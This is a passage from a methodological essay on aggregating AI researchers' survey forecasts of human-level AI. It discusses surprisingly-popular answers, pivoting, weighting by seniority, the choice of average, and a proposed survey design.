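The cap of 1/r also affects whom to invite. In the invented survey, the newcomers together could never count as more than two independent people, however many were invited. A few researchers who use different evidence or methods would add more, whether or not they are new to the field. Huang, Broomell and Golman, in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, also stress the value of panels with varied information and methods.

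### Asking people to guess the other answers

Two methods are designed to recover information that an ordinary average loses, without using experience or past scores. In both, each respondent gives her own answer and guesses what the others will say.

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted. For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everybody to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect most people to say yes. "No" is therefore more common than the group predicted, and the method picks it even if most people said yes.

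Suppose 40% of AI researchers say that a milestone will arrive within ten years, but on average they guess that only 25% will say so. The method would choose "yes", against the majority. It can be used before the outcome is known, which makes it attractive for HLMI. However, it works best when some people know the answer and understand why others get it wrong, and nobody knows the date of HLMI the way some people know a state capital.

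Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, developed a method called pivoting for numerical answers. In its simplest form, the analyst moves the average answer away from the average guess by the distance between them:

pivoted forecast = average answer + (average answer − average guess)

Pivoting addresses the problem of the ten honest forecasters in the first section, who all publish 14 years when the consensus is 20, although their combined evidence points to about 9. Each forecaster thinks the milestone is about 14 years away, so she expects the others' evidence to point to 14 on average and expects them to publish 17. Their average answer is 14 and their average guess about the others' answers is 17, which gives a pivoted forecast of 11.

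| Behaviour of the ten forecasters | Average answer | Average guess | Pivoted forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| All are honest | 14 years | 17 | 11 |
| All herd, halving their distance from the consensus | 17 years | 18.5 | 15.5 |
| All are honest, but their guess is a figure of 30 that they remember from an old survey | 14 years | 30 | −2 |

Pivoting helps in the first two cases, even if the analyst doesn't know whether anyone herded. In the third, it puts the milestone two years in the past. AI researchers could easily make the kind of mistake seen in that third case. An analyst should therefore publish the pivoted date beside the ordinary average, and be suspicious of the pivoted date if the guesses are far from the answers people actually gave.

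### How much the weights matter

Other choices in the analysis of ESPAI can matter more than weights for experience. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers with different fitted curves and averages, but did not weight newcomers and veterans differently.

Each respondent gave three points on a probability curve, and Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to them. This standard curve has only two parameters, so it can't always pass through all three points. In some of the worst cases, it matched two and the third had almost no effect on the fit. Adamczewski used a more flexible curve that matches every point and found that the combined forecast hardly changed.

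The choice of average had a larger effect. Grace and colleagues took the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year, while Adamczewski preferred the median. The median gives lower probabilities than the mean in the early years and higher ones later, so the group looks more certain. For HLMI, using the median leaves the 50% year much the same but moves the dates for low and high probabilities. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is an improvement.

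The effect of weighting also depends on which average is used. Suppose five people give a milestone chances of 1%, 5%, 10%, 60% and 90% by 2040. The mean is 33% and the median is 10%. If the last two are veterans and count double, the mean rises to 45% and the median to 60%. A weighted median can jump like this whenever opinion is split into two camps, and Adamczewski found such a split over whether machines could do every occupation by 2080 or 2100.

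The table compares the possible effects on the year with a 50% chance. The first two rows are invented cases. The second assumes an 11-year gap between newcomers and veterans, which the 2023 survey could easily have missed.

| Choice | Approximate change in the 50% year |
|---|---|
| Correcting for the low response of highly cited researchers, if they give dates ten years later | 0.6 years |
| Raising veterans from 20% to 68% of the weight, if they give dates 11 years later | 5 years |
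| Using a more flexible curve | Very small |
| Using the median of people's probabilities instead of the mean | Small, but larger for the 20% and 80% years |
| Asking for probabilities instead of years | 17 years |
| Combining the questions about tasks and occupations, as Adamczewski does, instead of using tasks alone | 26 years |
| Asking about occupations instead of tasks | 69 years |

Even giving veterans extreme weight would probably move the predicted date less than rewording the question would. The differences between individuals are larger still. In Adamczewski's combined analysis, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. A reader told only that weighting moved the average by five years might not realise how much respondents disagreed.

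### Objections to seniority weights

The main objection to weighting by seniority is that it uses seniority as a proxy for accuracy and independence without measuring either. *Identifying expertise and using it to extract the Wisdom of the Crowds*, an earlier draft of Budescu and Chen's paper, lists seniority among the possible bases for weights, together with education, professional status and track record. Neither Budescu and Chen's results nor Ban and Mansour's give much reason to choose it.

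The analyst would also have to choose a measure of seniority. This choice could determine whether weighting raises or lowers the estimated risk of extremely bad outcomes, because the least experienced ESPAI respondents differ from the others in one direction when experience is measured by citations and in the opposite direction when it is measured by years in the field.

An analyst can also count the same advantage twice when setting weights. Suppose she multiplies the representation weight of 1.45 by 2 because she thinks senior people are more accurate, and by 2 again because she thinks they are more independent. Each senior respondent would then count about six times as much as a junior one. But if senior people are more accurate only because they rely less on other people's forecasts, she should have doubled their weight just once.

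Weighting a few people heavily can also produce extreme results. Budescu and Chen cite this as a known problem when the weights are based on test questions that differ from the real question, and it seems at least as serious when the weights aren't based on any test.

Equal weights are still wrong when many newcomers rely on the same few forecasts. The remedy is to find out which forecasts each respondent relied on and give less weight to those who took their dates from the same source, including veterans. A newcomer who built her own model should keep her full weight.

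### A survey that could test the weights

A survey could collect the data these methods need in one sitting, but it would have to ask for respondents' blind answers before showing them the consensus.

| Stage | What respondents do | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Blind answer | Forecast HLMI before the survey shows them any other forecast | The closest available approach to an independent view |
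| Guess | Estimate the median answer of the other respondents | Pivoting, and a check on whether newcomers or veterans know the consensus better |
| Sources | Name the people, models, reports and AI systems they relied on, and say how much | An estimate of whose errors are likely to be alike |
| Short-range questions | Give the chance that each of about ten milestones will arrive by a fixed date in the next two years | Scores for accuracy, habitual lean and contribution |
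| Revision | Reconsider the HLMI forecast, after a random half have seen the consensus | A comparison of how far it moves newcomers and veterans |
| Background | Report several kinds of experience | Separate tests of each kind |

Unlike ESPAI's emails, the invitation should not link to the results of earlier rounds. Many respondents will have heard those results already, so the blind answer won't be fully independent, but leaving out the links at least avoids reminding them.

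In the revision stage, the half of respondents who don't see the consensus serve as a control, since people may change an answer just from thinking about it again. Suppose newcomers whose blind answer is 10 years see a consensus of 20 and move to 16 on average, while similar newcomers who don't see it move to 11. Seeing the consensus accounts for five of the six years. If veterans in the same position move only two years more than their controls, newcomers are more responsive to the consensus. Answers to the short-range questions can then give some indication of whether newcomers are too responsive.

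The survey should ask all respondents how many years they have spent in AI research, the year of their first AI publication, their age, their citation count, how many scored forecasts they have made, and how long they have thought about HLMI. It would also help to ask them all whether they work with unreleased systems. If the 2023 survey had recorded experience for everyone who forecast HLMI, its comparisons by experience could have been about as precise as its comparison by region.

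All this would make the questionnaire long, and busy people may not finish it. Grace and colleagues kept their survey short by giving each participant only some of the topics. A new survey could do the same, for example by asking everyone for their blind answer and experience and randomly assigning the other stages. It would then need more respondents to make each comparison.

Researchers should publish their definitions of newcomer and veteran, and any weights they plan to use, before they see the answers. With four measures of experience and three cut-offs for each, they could make 12 comparisons. If experience had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 46% chance that at least one was statistically significant. The comparisons would overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but an analyst who chose among them afterwards could still find support for a preferred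 date.

Every report of the results should give the equal-weight forecast first, next to separate forecasts for newcomers and veterans. Any weighted forecast can follow, with the exact weights and the reason for them. If the equal-weight date were 2047 and the weighted one 2052, readers could see that the five-year difference came from the weights, and could apply different ones if they disagreed.
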